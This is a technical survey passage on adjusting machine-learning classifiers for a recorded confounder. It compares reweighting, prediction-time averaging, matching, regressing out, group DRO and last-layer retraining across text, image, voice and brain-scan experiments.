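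## Other ways to use a recorded confounder

Besides using a recorded confounder U to weight the training examples, researchers have given U to the classifier as an input, averaged over it at prediction time, subtracted its effect from the features, and discarded examples until U and the label were balanced. Some of these methods are also called back-door adjustment, but they can lead to different predictions.

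### Averaging over the confounder at prediction time

Landeiro and Culotta's adjustment for text classifiers has two stages:

1. In training, add U to the features and fit a classifier that estimates p(y|x,u). Count how common each value of U is to get p(u).
2. To classify a new example, for which U is unknown, run the classifier once for each possible value of U and average the results, Σᵤ p(y|x,u) p(u).

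This is the adjustment formula with the label and features swapped, so Landeiro and Culotta write the result as p(y|do(x)), the distribution of the label if someone set the features. Little and Badawy instead use weights to estimate p(x|do(y)). Landeiro and Culotta do not interpret their version causally, so the useful comparison is between its predictions and those of a classifier trained on reweighted data.

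With exact weights, that classifier estimates Σᵤ q(y|x,u) q(u|x), where q refers to the reweighted data. The two averages differ in two ways:

- The probability p(y|x,u) is proportional to p(x|y,u) p(y|u), while q(y|x,u) is proportional to p(x|y,u) p(y). Averaging at prediction time therefore keeps p(y|u), which is the association that the weights remove.
- Averaging at prediction time uses the overall shares p(u) for every image, even if the pixels clearly show which lamp was on. The reweighted classifier uses q(u|x), which takes the pixels into account.

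The first difference appears on its own in the simulated example in which shape (X1) depends only on the digit and brightness (X2) only on the lamp. Once the lamp is known, brightness adds no information about the digit, and the log-odds of a 2 are 3x1 + 2.94 under the bright lamp and 3x1 − 2.94 under the dim one. For the earlier image with x1 = −0.5 and x2 = 2, the probability of a 2 is 81% if the lamp was bright and 1% if it was dim, and the average of the two is 41%. The reweighted classifier gives 18%, which is correct if lamp and digit are unrelated.

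Both methods still predict a 6. Both boundaries lie at x1 = 0, where the offsets of 2.94 cancel because the two lamps are equally common. If 85% of the images were bright, with 2s still making up 95% of the bright images and 5% of the dark ones, averaging at prediction time would move the boundary to x1 = −0.86. Back-door weights that keep the observed label shares would move it to −0.49, and weights that make the digits equally common would leave it at 0.

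### Tests on tweets and film reviews

Landeiro and Culotta tested their method by controlling how strongly the label and confounder were associated. One task was again to distinguish Twitter users in New York from those in Los Angeles, with gender as the confounder. The 6,000 users included equal numbers of men and women in each city. They selected users so that the share of men who lived in New York varied from 10% to 90%, separately for the training and test sets, while the overall shares of each city and gender stayed fixed. They drew five pairs of training and test sets for each combination of training and test shares.

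They compared two strengths of their adjustment with four other methods:

- plain logistic regression, which ignores gender;
- subsampling to equal numbers of all four combinations of city and gender;
- matching, which pairs each user with one of the same gender from the other city;
- "sum out", which predicts city and gender together and then adds up the probabilities for each city.

When the correlation between city and gender differed by at least 0.6 between training and test data, the stronger adjustment and subsampling were the most accurate. They beat plain logistic regression and matching by about 20 percentage points, the weaker adjustment by 15, and summing out by up to 30. When the correlation did not change, the stronger adjustment was about two points less accurate than the best method.

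The experiment did not include weighted training. The closest method it tested was subsampling, which makes every combination of city and gender equally common. Back-door weights would do the same here, because the cities were equally common and so were the genders. In the most lopsided training sets, subsampling keeps 20% of the users, while back-door weights would give an effective sample size of 36% of the full set. Weighted logistic regression should therefore have been competitive, but the experiment did not test this.

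The second task was to tell positive from negative film reviews, using 50,000 reviews from IMDb. The confounder was whether the film was horror. The two versions of the adjustment were again the most robust, but the differences were much smaller, which Landeiro and Culotta attribute to the small number of horror films. Across both tasks, they compared the stronger adjustment with plain logistic regression at 32 levels of shift. The adjustment was significantly better at 19 levels and worse at 8.

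In a third experiment, they did not manipulate the shift. They predicted the party of members of the US Congress from tweets, with the topic (health care or anything else) as the confounder. They trained on four-week periods in late 2013 and tested on periods from January 2014 to August 2016, with different politicians in the training and test data. The correlation between party and topic was up to 0.4 lower in the test data than in training. Plain logistic regression had an F1 score of 0.785 when the correlation had not changed and 0.64 at the largest shift, where the adjusted classifier scored about eight points higher. Naturally occurring shifts can therefore be large enough to lower a classifier's performance, although these were far smaller than the most extreme ones in the Twitter test.

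### Why the scale of the confounder matters

Adding gender to thousands of word features can change the classifier substantially because of the L2 penalty, which grows with the square of each coefficient. If the recorded gender explains part of the difference between the cities, words that merely indicate gender tend to get smaller coefficients.

The strength of this effect depends on the number that encodes the confounder. Landeiro and Culotta add one feature for each gender, set to v if the user has that gender and 0 otherwise. To raise the log-odds by 3, the feature needs a coefficient of 3 if v = 1 but only 0.3 if v = 10. The penalty on the coefficient falls from 9 to 0.09, so the classifier relies more on the recorded gender and less on the words. The stronger adjustment in the experiments uses v = 10.

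The changes in the coefficients were consistent with this explanation. When 90% of the New Yorkers in the training set were men, the stronger adjustment moved the coefficients of words such as "makeup" and "bestie" close to zero, while the coefficients of words such as "brooklyn" and "dodgers" kept most of their size. For large shifts, accuracy was low when v was below 0.1 and levelled off about 15 points higher from v = 10.

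To choose v, Landeiro and Culotta draw many training and validation sets from the original training data, with different associations between label and confounder, and pick the value that maximises

mean(F1) − (1/λ) × standard deviation(F1)

A smaller λ puts more emphasis on robustness. On the Twitter task, the default λ = 1 selects v = 10, a large λ selects v = 5, and a small λ selects v = 50. Back-door weights have no such setting because the desired distribution determines them.

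### When adjusting for gender hurt

The method was tested on predicting whether Yelp reviews were positive. The two confounders were the reviewer's gender and whether the business sold food or drink. Compared with plain logistic regression, adjustment improved F1 by up to 20% when the association between sentiment and type of business shifted, but reduced it slightly when the association between sentiment and gender shifted.

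Landeiro and Culotta found that men and women wrote very similar reviews. A classifier trained to guess the reviewer's gender from the text reached an F1 of only 0.64. Plain logistic regression could therefore make little use of gender as a cue, and adding gender as an input encouraged overfitting without preventing much harm. Weighting would have a similar drawback here, because balancing a variable that barely affects the features reduces the effective sample size for little benefit. When they replaced gender with the location of the business as the second confounder, adjustment improved F1 by up to 15% and never reduced it by more than 2%.

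### A recent use in reward models

*Causal Reward Adjustment* (Song, Song et al., 2025) applies prediction-time averaging to process reward models, which score each step of a language model's solution to a problem. A search procedure then keeps the highest-scoring solutions. Wrong steps sometimes get high scores, which Song and colleagues attribute to features such as style or length that also influenced the scores in the training data.

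No one recorded these features, so the method looks for them inside the reward model:

1. Train a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses the reward model's internal activity as a small number of active features from a large set.
2. Find the features whose activity differs most between wrong steps with high scores and all other steps.
3. Set these features to each of a range of values in turn, and let the reward model score the step again each time.
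4. Average the scores, weighting each value by how common it is in the data.

Song and colleagues tested the method with three small language models and two reward models. Accuracy improved in all twelve comparisons. On average, it rose from 57.3% to 60.2% on MATH (competition problems) and from 77.9% to 79.5% on GSM8K (school-level word problems). Changing randomly chosen features had almost no effect on the scores, so the gains depended on which features were changed.

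The causal interpretation is less convincing than the results. The text being scored determines the confounder's value, so the data contain no examples of the same text with another value. Step 3 has to produce them by editing the model's internal activity. The result is a back-door adjustment only if the edited scores match what people would have assigned to such texts. The improvement in accuracy does not establish this, since muting any feature that misleads the reward model could also raise accuracy.

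### Using U as an input or subtracting its effect

Even if U is known at prediction time, adding it as an ordinary input instead of averaging over it gives the classifier the cue it should not use. In the example with separate shape and brightness features, the boundary moves to x1 = −0.98 under the bright lamp and to 0.98 under the dim one. Accuracy is then 98% on a confounded test set, 85% on an unconfounded one and 71% on a reversed one, compared with 93% on all three for exact weights. To correct this, one can divide p(y|x,u) by p(y|u), multiply by p(y) and rescale so that the probabilities add up to one. In this example, that removes the offset of 2.94 and gives the same predictions as the weights.

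Another common approach, especially in brain imaging, is to regress the confounder out. The analyst fits a line that predicts each feature from U, subtracts the prediction, and trains the classifier on what remains. But if U and Y are associated, the subtraction also removes part of the label's effect. In the example with an ink pixel and a corner pixel, the ink pixel is X1 = Y + U + ε₁. Its average at a given U is 1.9U, because Y itself averages 0.9U. Subtracting that average leaves Y − 0.9U + ε₁. For images that follow the main pattern, in which U equals Y, this is 0.1Y + ε₁, so almost nothing of the digit is left.

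With unlimited data, the methods have these accuracies in the pixel example:

| Method | Needs U at prediction | Confounded test | Unconfounded test | Reversed test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact back-door weights | No | 90% | 79% | 68% |
| Averaging over U at prediction | No | 95% | 74% | 52% |
| U as an input | Yes | 96% | 66% | 35% |
| U regressed out | Yes | 56% | 76% | 95% |

Averaging at prediction time does worse than weighting on the last two test sets because it ignores the corner pixel, which gives no further information about the digit once the lamp is known. The weighted classifier uses that pixel to subtract part of the lamp's effect. Regressing out reverses the direction of the dependence, so the classifier does best on images where the training pattern is reversed.

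### Equal cells, discarding and matching

Several other methods balance the table of labels and confounder values, and when both are evenly distributed, as in the original 1,000 digits, they have the same target as back-door weights. The less tidy dataset, in which 38% of the images show a 2 and 20% are bright, separates them. For the methods that weight or reuse images, the cell entries below are total weights, scaled to add up to 1,000:

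| Method | Bright 2 | Dark 2 | Bright 6 | Dark 6 | Bright share | Effective sample size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original images, with or without U as an input | 180 | 200 | 20 | 600 | 20% | 1,000 |
| Back-door weights | 76 | 304 | 124 | 496 | 20% | 598 |
| Matching with reuse | 100 | 400 | 100 | 400 | 20% | 616 |
| Equal weight for every cell | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 | 50% | 257 |
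| Discarding until cells are equal | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 50% | 80 |
| One-to-one matching without reuse | 20 | 200 | 20 | 200 | 9% | 440 |

Every row except the first makes digit and brightness independent, and none of the methods changes how images vary within a cell, except by chance. The methods differ in how common they make each digit and each lamp. Equal cells correspond to an experiment in which half of the images are bright. The pixel near the bottom left would then be lit in 60% of the 2s, compared with 48% in an experiment with the original mix of lamps.

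Making the cells of a four-cell table equal requires a weight of 0.25/p(y,u), while the back-door weight is p(y) p(u) / p(y,u). The two weights agree only if p(y) p(u) is 0.25 in every cell, which requires both labels and both confounder values to be equally common. If only the confounder values are equally common, the methods differ only in the label shares, which one can choose freely.

Someone who cares about accuracy on the rarest combination may still prefer equal cells. Weighting the cells equally reduces the effective sample size, because the 20 bright 6s then carry a quarter of the total weight instead of an eighth. Discarding images until the cells are equal leaves only 80, and adding more confounders would shrink the smallest cell further.

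Matching with reuse follows Landeiro and Culotta's procedure. Each image gets a partner that shows the other digit under the same lamp, so the 180 bright 2s share the 20 bright 6s as partners. On average, this gives the same totals as back-door weights with equal label shares, but training differs because their classifier learns to tell the two members of each pair apart. Surprisingly, given this balance, matching did no better than plain logistic regression under the strongest shifts in the Twitter experiment.

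One-to-one matching without reuse instead keeps only as many pairs under each lamp as there are images of the rarer digit. It discards 560 of the 1,000 images and lowers the share of bright images to 9%, which changes the population the classifier learns about.

### The same weights in fairness research

*Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination* (Kamiran and Calders, 2011) uses the back-door weight to try to make a classifier's positive predictions equally common in two groups, such as men and women, even though the training data favour one of them. The method, reweighing, gives each example the weight p(y) p(u) / p(y,u), where U is the group.

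Their example has ten job applicants. Four of the five men and two of the five women were hired. If hiring were independent of sex, 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of the applicants would be hired women, but the actual share is 20%, so each hired woman gets a weight of 1.5. The other weights are 0.67 for each rejected woman, 0.75 for each hired man and 2 for the rejected man. In the weighted data, 60% of the men and 60% of the women were hired.

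Kamiran and Calders use the same formula but do not derive it from a causal graph. In one of their main scenarios, the labels are unjust. If an employer wrongly rejected a qualified woman, reweighing reduces the weight of her example but still treats the rejection as correct. Kamiran and Calders also describe massaging, which changes the labels of borderline cases.

Balanced training data do not guarantee balanced predictions either. In the pixel example, half of the bright images and half of the dark ones in an unconfounded test set are 2s, but the classifier trained with exact weights labels 62% of the bright images and 38% of the dark ones as 2s. Kamiran and Calders expect only that reweighing will probably make predictions less discriminatory, and they test this experimentally.

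For learning methods that do not accept weights, Kamiran and Calders propose two kinds of resampling. Uniform sampling draws at random from each of the four cells until the cell reaches its expected size. This resembles causal bootstrapping but fixes the number of draws per cell, so no association between label and confounder remains by chance. Preferential sampling instead duplicates or removes the examples closest to the decision boundary. They report that it reduces discrimination effectively with little loss of accuracy, but it changes p(x|y,u), so it is not a back-door adjustment.

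Reweighing is now part of AIF360, a software toolkit for fairness. Liang, Hsieh and Lee object in *A refined reweighing technique for nondiscriminatory classification* that it uses only sensitive attributes, and they propose refined weights. In back-door adjustment, however, the weights must depend only on the label y and the confounder u, because weights that varied with other features within a (y,u) cell would distort p(x|y,u).

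### Weighted support vector machines for brain scans

The same weights appeared in brain imaging before causal bootstrapping. In *Addressing Confounding in Predictive Models with an Application to Neuroimaging*, Linn, Gaonkar and colleagues (2015) wanted to separate the effects of disease on the brain from those of age, when patients tend to be older than healthy volunteers. They derived the weight p(y)/p(y|u), assuming overlap and no missing confounder, and estimated p(y|u) by logistic regression.

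Their classifier is a support vector machine, which looks for the boundary with the widest empty margin between the two groups. Its soft-margin form allows some examples to lie inside the margin or on the wrong side, and measures each violation by a slack ξₙ. The weighted version minimises

½‖v‖² + C Σₙ wₙ ξₙ

where v contains the coefficients of the features and C sets the penalty for violations.

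The weights act only through the slacks, so they have no effect in the hard-margin form, which allows no violations and therefore has no slacks. That form can be used when a flat boundary separates the two groups perfectly. Such a boundary usually exists in brain imaging, because a scan can have more than a million features and a study may include only a few hundred people. Linn and colleagues suggest reducing the number of features first.

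Linn and colleagues compared the weighted machine with an unadjusted machine and with two ways of regressing the confounder out, using 1,000 simulated datasets with 300 people and 100 features each. The weighted machine had the highest median accuracy on unconfounded test data and the coefficients closest to the correct ones. But it produced more outliers than the regression methods, apparently because a few datasets contained very large weights.

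They then used real scans of 224 healthy people and 327 people with mild cognitive impairment, reduced to the volumes of 137 brain regions. No one knows the correct coefficients for these data, so they used a machine trained on one-to-one age-matched pairs as the standard. The distance from its coefficients was 0.52 for the weighted machine, 0.56 and 0.58 for the two regression methods, and 0.76 without adjustment. All the methods found similar patterns, and the matched sample only estimates the correct coefficients, so the weighted machine's small lead over regression is weak evidence, though its larger lead over the unadjusted machine is more informative.

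Linn and colleagues do not recommend the weights for every purpose. If a disease is more common at older ages, balancing age between the groups could make a diagnostic test for the general population less accurate. For such a test, they advise weighting the data to resemble the population in which doctors will use it.

In *Predictive modelling using neuroimaging data in the presence of confounds*, Rao, Monteiro and Mourao-Miranda (2017) define a confounder as a variable that affects the scans and whose association with the target differs between the sample and this population of interest. If the variable and the target are independent in that population, the correct weight is again p(y)/p(y|u).

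Their experiments are less encouraging. In one, they predicted dementia test scores from brain scans, with gender as the confounder. In the other, they predicted age, with the hospital as the confounder. They trained on biased samples of 100 and 80 people and tested on samples without the bias. Across both tasks, neither weighting nor regressing out gave more accurate predictions than ignoring the confounder, and adding it as an input made them less accurate. Training on unbiased samples of the same size did improve accuracy, so the confounding had caused some loss of accuracy that the methods failed to recover. One likely reason is that each scan had more than 150,000 features. With that many features, a linear model can fit 100 people closely under almost any weights, so the weights have little influence on what it learns.

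## Classifiers trained on reweighted images and recordings

Weighting did not make predictions more accurate in Rao and colleagues' brain-scan experiments, but it has worked better on images and voice recordings. The size of the gain depends on how the test data are built, how easily the classifier can recognise the label without the confounder, and whether the classifier is large enough to fit every training example.

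### Four kinds of test set

Gowda and colleagues tested their classifiers on confounded, unconfounded and reversed test sets, and also on unconfounded data from a source missing from the training data, such as a third hospital.

A classifier that ignores the confounder should score about the same on the confounded, unconfounded and reversed sets. A lower score on the unseen source is harder to interpret, because a new hospital differs in other ways too.

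For accuracy, two of these scores determine a third. Pooling equal numbers of confounded and reversed examples gives an unconfounded set, so

reversed accuracy = 2 × unconfounded accuracy − confounded accuracy

This requires examples with the same label and confounder value to be of the same kind in all three sets. It does not work for the AUC, which compares pairs of examples.

### Splitting before resampling

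Having copies of the same image in both the training and test data can hide a complete failure to generalise. A classifier that classifies ordinary digits by brightness and has memorised the 50 exceptions would get almost every resampled test image right, but only half of new unconfounded images.

The safe order is to split the original examples, then use only the training set to estimate p(y|u) and resample. All recordings or X-rays from one person should be on the same side of the split, because a classifier can also learn to recognise individual people.

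This leaves few rare examples for testing. A fifth of the digits contains only ten or so, which limits an unconfounded test set without repeats to about 20 images. Experimenters who add the confounder themselves avoid this problem because they can brighten any held-out image.

### Random forests on digits and voices

Little and Badawy trained random forests, collections of decision trees that vote on the answer. For the task with brightened 2s and 6s, they used about 2,000 images and picked a different one each time.

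In the voice task, classifiers used nine acoustic features of a recording to tell whether the speaker had Parkinson's disease. Laboratories in the United States, Turkey and Spain made the 1,191 recordings of people holding a steady vowel, and the laboratory was the confounder. Little and Badawy repeated each experiment ten times. The reversed scores below follow from the other two.

| Task and training data | Confounded test | Unconfounded test | Reversed test (calculated) |
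| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digits, confounded | 96% | 58% | 20% |
| Digits, resampled | 97% | 93% | 89% |
| Voices, confounded | 90% | 57% | 24% |
| Voices, resampled | 73% | 69% | 65% |

The digit forest trained on confounded data did little more than detect brightness. Its scores imply that it correctly classified nearly all images that followed the pattern but only about 16% of the exceptions. After resampling, the implied figures were about 97% and 89%.

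Little and Badawy also tested their front-door weights on digits, without using the brightness. Accuracy on the unconfounded test set rose from 52% to 86%. The highest achievable accuracy was about 95%, because the digit in the image matched the label only 95% of the time.

The voice forest trained on confounded data also relied heavily on the confounder. Guessing from the recording's laboratory alone could have scored 92.5% on the confounded test set, slightly more than the forest's 90%.

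### How far to trust the voice results

The laboratories already differed in language and procedure, but Little and Badawy artificially strengthened the association between laboratory and disease. The experiment therefore shows what happens under very strong confounding and does not measure how strong the confounding was in the original data.

Little and Badawy drew recordings with replacement, which creates copies. They shuffled the recordings and split them into separate samples, but they do not say whether they drew the copies before or after the split. They also do not mention keeping each speaker's recordings in the same sample. The title of the Spanish dataset includes "replicated acoustic features", which suggests several recordings per person, so the same voices may occur in both training and test data.

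Such overlap would make all the scores too high. It could also exaggerate the benefit of resampling, which gives extra weight to recordings from the rare combinations of laboratory and disease. These combinations are common in the unconfounded test set, so a forest would gain the most there from memorising those voices.

### What the adjustment costs

Resampling reduced accuracy on the confounded voice test from 90% to 73%. If a clinic expects recordings from the same laboratories with the same imbalance, the unadjusted forest is the better choice.

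Most real uses will fall between the confounded and unconfounded test sets. Among recordings from the two laboratories strongly tied to the disease, the laboratory matched the label in about 95% of the confounded data and 50% of the unconfounded data. By interpolation, the unadjusted forest is more accurate than the adjusted one when this share exceeds about 68%. For the digits, the corresponding share is about 96%, so resampling loses almost no accuracy there.

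The difference probably comes from how easy the labels are to recognise. A forest can distinguish a 2 from a 6 by shape almost perfectly, without using brightness. Nine voice features carry a weaker signal, but it is unclear how weak, because Little and Badawy did not train a forest on unconfounded recordings for comparison. The weights may also cause part of the loss, because they reduce the effective sample size to about a fifth.

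### Deep networks and chest X-rays

Gowda and colleagues also trained deep networks to detect a partly collapsed lung in their Boston and Stanford X-rays with the hospital on record. In the most extreme version, 95% of the films with one label came from one hospital and 95% of the films with the other label came from the other. X-rays from the NIH served as the unseen source. The scores are AUCs:

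| Training method | Unconfounded test | Reversed test | Unseen hospital |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No adjustment | 0.581 | 0.091 | 0.643 |
| Hospital as an extra input | 0.593 | 0.075 | – |
| Causal bootstrapping | 0.730 | 0.728 | 0.740 |
| Plain rebalancing | 0.743 | 0.756 | 0.746 |

Ranking the films by hospital alone would give an AUC of 0.5 on the unconfounded test set and 0.05 on the reversed one. The unadjusted network was not much better. Its AUC on the reversed set was 0.09, meaning it ranked a film with the condition above one without it 9% of the time.

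The unadjusted network did better at the unseen hospital than on the unconfounded mix of films from familiar hospitals. This is probably because the hospital cue was nearly constant across films from a single hospital, so it had little effect on how the network ranked them. A test at a new hospital can therefore understate how much a classifier relies on the confounder, and a test set with the confounding reversed reveals more of that reliance.

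The classifier trained with causal bootstrapping scores nearly the same on the unconfounded and reversed sets, so the method removed almost all of its dependence on the hospital. Exact weights left a clear gap between those two tests in the pixel example, but hospitals are probably much easier to detect from the features than the confounder in that example.

Plain rebalancing worked at least as well. For each label, it duplicates films from the rarer hospital until both hospitals are equally common. If the labels and hospitals are equally common overall, this has the same target distribution as the back-door weights, so the scores should be similar. Rebalancing's lead on the reversed set was small (0.028) but larger than the reported variation between runs. It may have done better because it keeps every film, while random drawing leaves out more than half of those from the more common hospital.

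When the confounder was recorded, the causal method was no more accurate than rebalancing. The causal graph is still useful for deciding whether the data should be balanced by hospital. It can also be used to derive weights in some cases where nobody recorded the confounder and plain rebalancing is impossible.

Gowda and colleagues found the same pattern in detecting tumours in tissue images from different hospitals and in estimating wealth from satellite images of different African countries. They varied the association between label and confounder from 65% to 95%. When it was weak, the unadjusted networks performed only slightly worse. At 95%, performance fell more on harder tasks. Networks that predicted the label less accurately from unconfounded data relied more on a confounder when one was present.

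### Why weights can lose their effect

The main objection to weighting is that its effect can fade over long training. Byrd and Lipton observed this in networks that fit their training data perfectly, which can end up with nearly the same decision boundary whatever the weights.

The reason lies in the loss. With the usual logistic loss, an example on the correct side of the boundary contributes approximately exp(−score) once its score is large. If a linear classifier gets every training example right, doubling all its coefficients doubles every score and reduces every loss, but the boundary stays where it is. The coefficients therefore keep growing. Let s be their overall size and mₙ the distance of example n from the boundary. The weighted loss on that example is then approximately

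wₙ exp(−s mₙ) = exp(−s (mₙ − log(wₙ)/s))

A weight of wₙ thus has the same effect as moving the example closer to the boundary by log(wₙ)/s. For a weight of 19, this distance is 0.29 when s is 10 and 0.003 when s is 1,000. As s grows, the boundary comes to depend only on the positions of the examples and approaches the maximum-margin boundary, which lies as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side. A hard-margin support vector machine finds the same boundary.

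Resampling does not avoid the problem, because copies of an image have the same position as the original, but discarding images can. In the example with 80 illegible digits, discarding common images until all four combinations have 25 images each leaves only about eight illegible ones. A network that uses shape has to memorise those eight, while one that uses brightness still has to memorise 50 exceptions.

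Causal bootstrapping has a similar side effect when the training set is resampled only once, because the resampled set leaves out more than half of the common digits but almost none of the exceptions. Drawing a new batch at every training step avoids this.

### Early evidence that weights fade

The maximum-margin result is a theorem about linear classifiers, and Byrd and Lipton tested whether ordinary neural networks behave similarly. They trained a network to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 images of each, and weighted mistakes on one class up to 256 times as heavily as mistakes on the other. After 1,000 passes through the data, the weighting had no clear effect on the share of test images that the network labelled as dogs.

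The networks also agreed on individual images. On average, 82% of the networks trained with different example weights gave a test image the same label, compared with 78% of networks trained with the same example weights but different random starting points. Changing the example weights therefore affected the predictions no more than restarting the training. Discarding examples from one class did change the predictions.

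These were weights on whole classes, not on combinations of label and confounder. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* covers the case with a confounder. Its experiments used weights that give every combination the same total, and measured worst-group accuracy:

- **CelebA:** The smallest network made errors on its training data and had a worst-group accuracy of about 74%. The largest networks fitted the training data perfectly and scored below 40%.
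- **Waterbirds:** A small model with 90 random features scored about 73%. Models large enough to fit every training image scored 58% at best.

Average accuracy rose with model size in both cases, so choosing a model by average accuracy alone would have favored the larger one. In a simulation, large models did worse on the worst group only if the common combinations were much more frequent and the confounder was easier to detect than the label. Discarding common examples worked well, with a large model trained on less than 5% of the data doing about as well as a small one trained on the full dataset.

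*Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) later gave a formal account of how weights interact with gradient descent and the margin. Despite the effect, not every weighted network ends up relying on the confounder. Gowda and colleagues' X-ray networks did not, so their training evidently ended before that happened or led to a different solution.

### Regularisation and early stopping

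One response is to prevent the network from fitting the training data perfectly. It must then make some errors, and the weights influence which ones.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, demonstrated this with a related method, group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO). Instead of using fixed weights, it minimises the loss on whichever combination of label and confounder currently has the highest loss. They compared it with ordinary training on Waterbirds, CelebA and the sentence pairs of MultiNLI. Each cell gives worst-group test accuracy for ordinary training and then for group DRO:

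| Training setting | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard, until the network fits the data | 60%, 77% | 41%, 41% | 66%, 66% |
| Strong L2 penalty | 21%, 85% | 38%, 87% | – |
| Early stopping | 7%, 86% | 25%, 88% | 66%, 78% |

Without extra regularisation, group DRO helped only on Waterbirds, but it helped a great deal with a strong penalty or early stopping. Regularisation alone made ordinary training worse on both image datasets, because the network no longer memorised the rare training images and ordinary training did not otherwise push it to classify them correctly. When both methods were stopped early, group DRO's average accuracy was only one to three percentage points below that of ordinary training.

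The penalty had to be 10,000 times the default on Waterbirds and 1,000 times the default on CelebA, but a stronger penalty did not help on MultiNLI. The strength therefore has to be chosen using validation data. Choosing it this way resolves Byrd and Lipton's question about how much regularisation to use only if the validation data contain enough rare examples.

Early stopping fits common practice, because many networks never train long enough for the weights' effect to fade. Byrd and Lipton found that, under extreme weights, a language model usually fine-tuned for three or four passes needed more than 100 before its predictions settled. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) distinguishes the limit of endless training from training that stops after a finite number of steps, where the weights still affect the theoretical bound on test error.

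Too little regularisation is also a risk when the training data are not reweighted. In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025), a large two-layer network trained on either coloured digits or photographs of boats and trucks, unlike linear regression, still relied on spurious features when the penalty was close to zero.

### Retraining only the last layer

Another response is to retrain only the classifier's last layer, a linear model that turns the network's learned features into a prediction. Last-layer retraining first trains the whole network normally, then freezes the other layers and trains the last one again on held-out data. Deep feature reweighting, the original version, uses held-out data in which every combination of label and confounder is equally common. It can work if the network has learned to detect the right feature but its last layer relies too much on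 the confounder.

Earlier studies had reported gains from retraining the last layer even when the held-out data were as unbalanced as the training data. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) suspected that the maximum margin was helping in this case, but their experiments did not support this. The last layer had still not converged to the maximum-margin boundary after ten times the usual number of training steps, and the margins had little relation to accuracy on each group.

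Hill and colleagues varied the size of the rare groups from 5% to 100% of that of the common ones, separately in the original training data and in the data for last-layer retraining. Retraining clearly improved worst-group accuracy only when its data were better balanced than the original training data. Much of its earlier success came from class weights or differently composed validation data, which had indirectly improved the balance.

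This supports the use of a recorded confounder, but retraining the last layer still requires balance. Retraining that layer does have a practical advantage. Weighting the classes while training the whole network gave poor results on CelebA, but retraining the last layer with balanced classes corrected the problem. Hill and colleagues attribute this to the greater stability of training one linear layer on fixed features.

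The last layer can still be too flexible for the usual weights. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, analysed retraining on data that no linear boundary separates perfectly. They considered two classes without a confounder. Let r be the share of the rarer class and δ the number of features divided by the number of retraining examples. For Gaussian features and a squared loss, the weight that gives both classes the same error rate is

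(1 − r)/r + [(1 − r)/r − 1] × δ/(2r − δ)

The first term is the standard weight, the ratio of the class sizes. With r = 0.2 and δ = 0.2, the standard weight is 4, but the formula gives 7. The formula applies only if δ is less than 2r. Above that limit, no finite weight makes the error rates equal.

Holstege and colleagues wanted the lowest expected error on a given test mix, so their weights for limited data were less extreme than the standard ones. Stromberg and colleagues wanted the classifier to do as well on the rarer class as on the common one, even if it did worse on the common class. The choice of weights therefore depends on whether the user wants to minimize expected error or protect the rarer class. Neither result gives the correct weights for a confounder in a deep network.

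### Two studies from 2026

Fixed weights can still work in a single ordinary training run. Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, calculate a weight for each example in three steps:

1. Take a small validation set with recorded confounders and build a reference set from it in which the rare combinations count more.
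2. Within each label, calculate the cheapest way to transform the training data into the reference set, where moving an example between dissimilar images costs more. This is an optimal transport problem. Its solution gives each training example a number f, which indicates how much the total cost would rise if that example counted more.
3. Give each example a weight proportional to exp(−f/τ), where τ controls how uneven the weights are.

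The training examples themselves need no record of the confounder. The resulting worst-group accuracies match or exceed those of methods that do use such records:

| Training method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments (toxic online comments) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unweighted | 63% | 48% | 59% |
| Last layer retrained on balanced data | 90% | 81% | 58% |
| Group DRO | 91% | 89% | 69% |
| Optimal transport weights | 91% | 90% | 71% |

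Reweighting also worked well when some labels were incorrect. When Jo and colleagues flipped 30% of the Waterbirds training labels at random, their method still scored 85%, while group DRO fell to 52%. Group DRO concentrates on examples with a high loss, which mislabelled images usually have.

These results count against the claim that fixed weights have no lasting effect in large networks. They are weaker evidence for back-door weights, because the method gives different weights to images with the same label and background. A water bird photographed in front of both land and water, for example, gets more weight than one on open water. This changes p(x|y,u), which back-door adjustment leaves unchanged.

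The average weights also leave much of the association in place. They imply that about 78% of the water birds and 52% of the land birds have a water background after weighting. The high worst-group accuracy therefore cannot come from complete balance between bird and background. It may be partly due to the choice of images within each combination, or to the network's training time and penalty.

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, examined a less favourable situation, in which data are scarce and the confounder is strongly tied to the label in both the training and validation data. They compared deep feature reweighting and group DRO with methods that use explanations of a network's decisions to correct it. The explanation-based methods generally did better, and counterfactual knowledge distillation was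 the most consistent. It makes small changes to images until the network's prediction changes, then adds such images to the training data. It can therefore supply examples that the original data lack, which reweighting cannot do.

The comparison did not include back-door weights, and it applied group DRO only to networks that had already learned the confounder. But Delzer and Bender also found that they had too few rare examples in the validation data to choose settings reliably, and this problem applies to any method that relies on regularisation or early stopping. If a network's true accuracy on a rare combination is 80% and the validation set contains ten such images, the standard error of the measured accuracy is about 13 percentage points, so a five-point difference between two penalties or stopping times could easily be due to chance.
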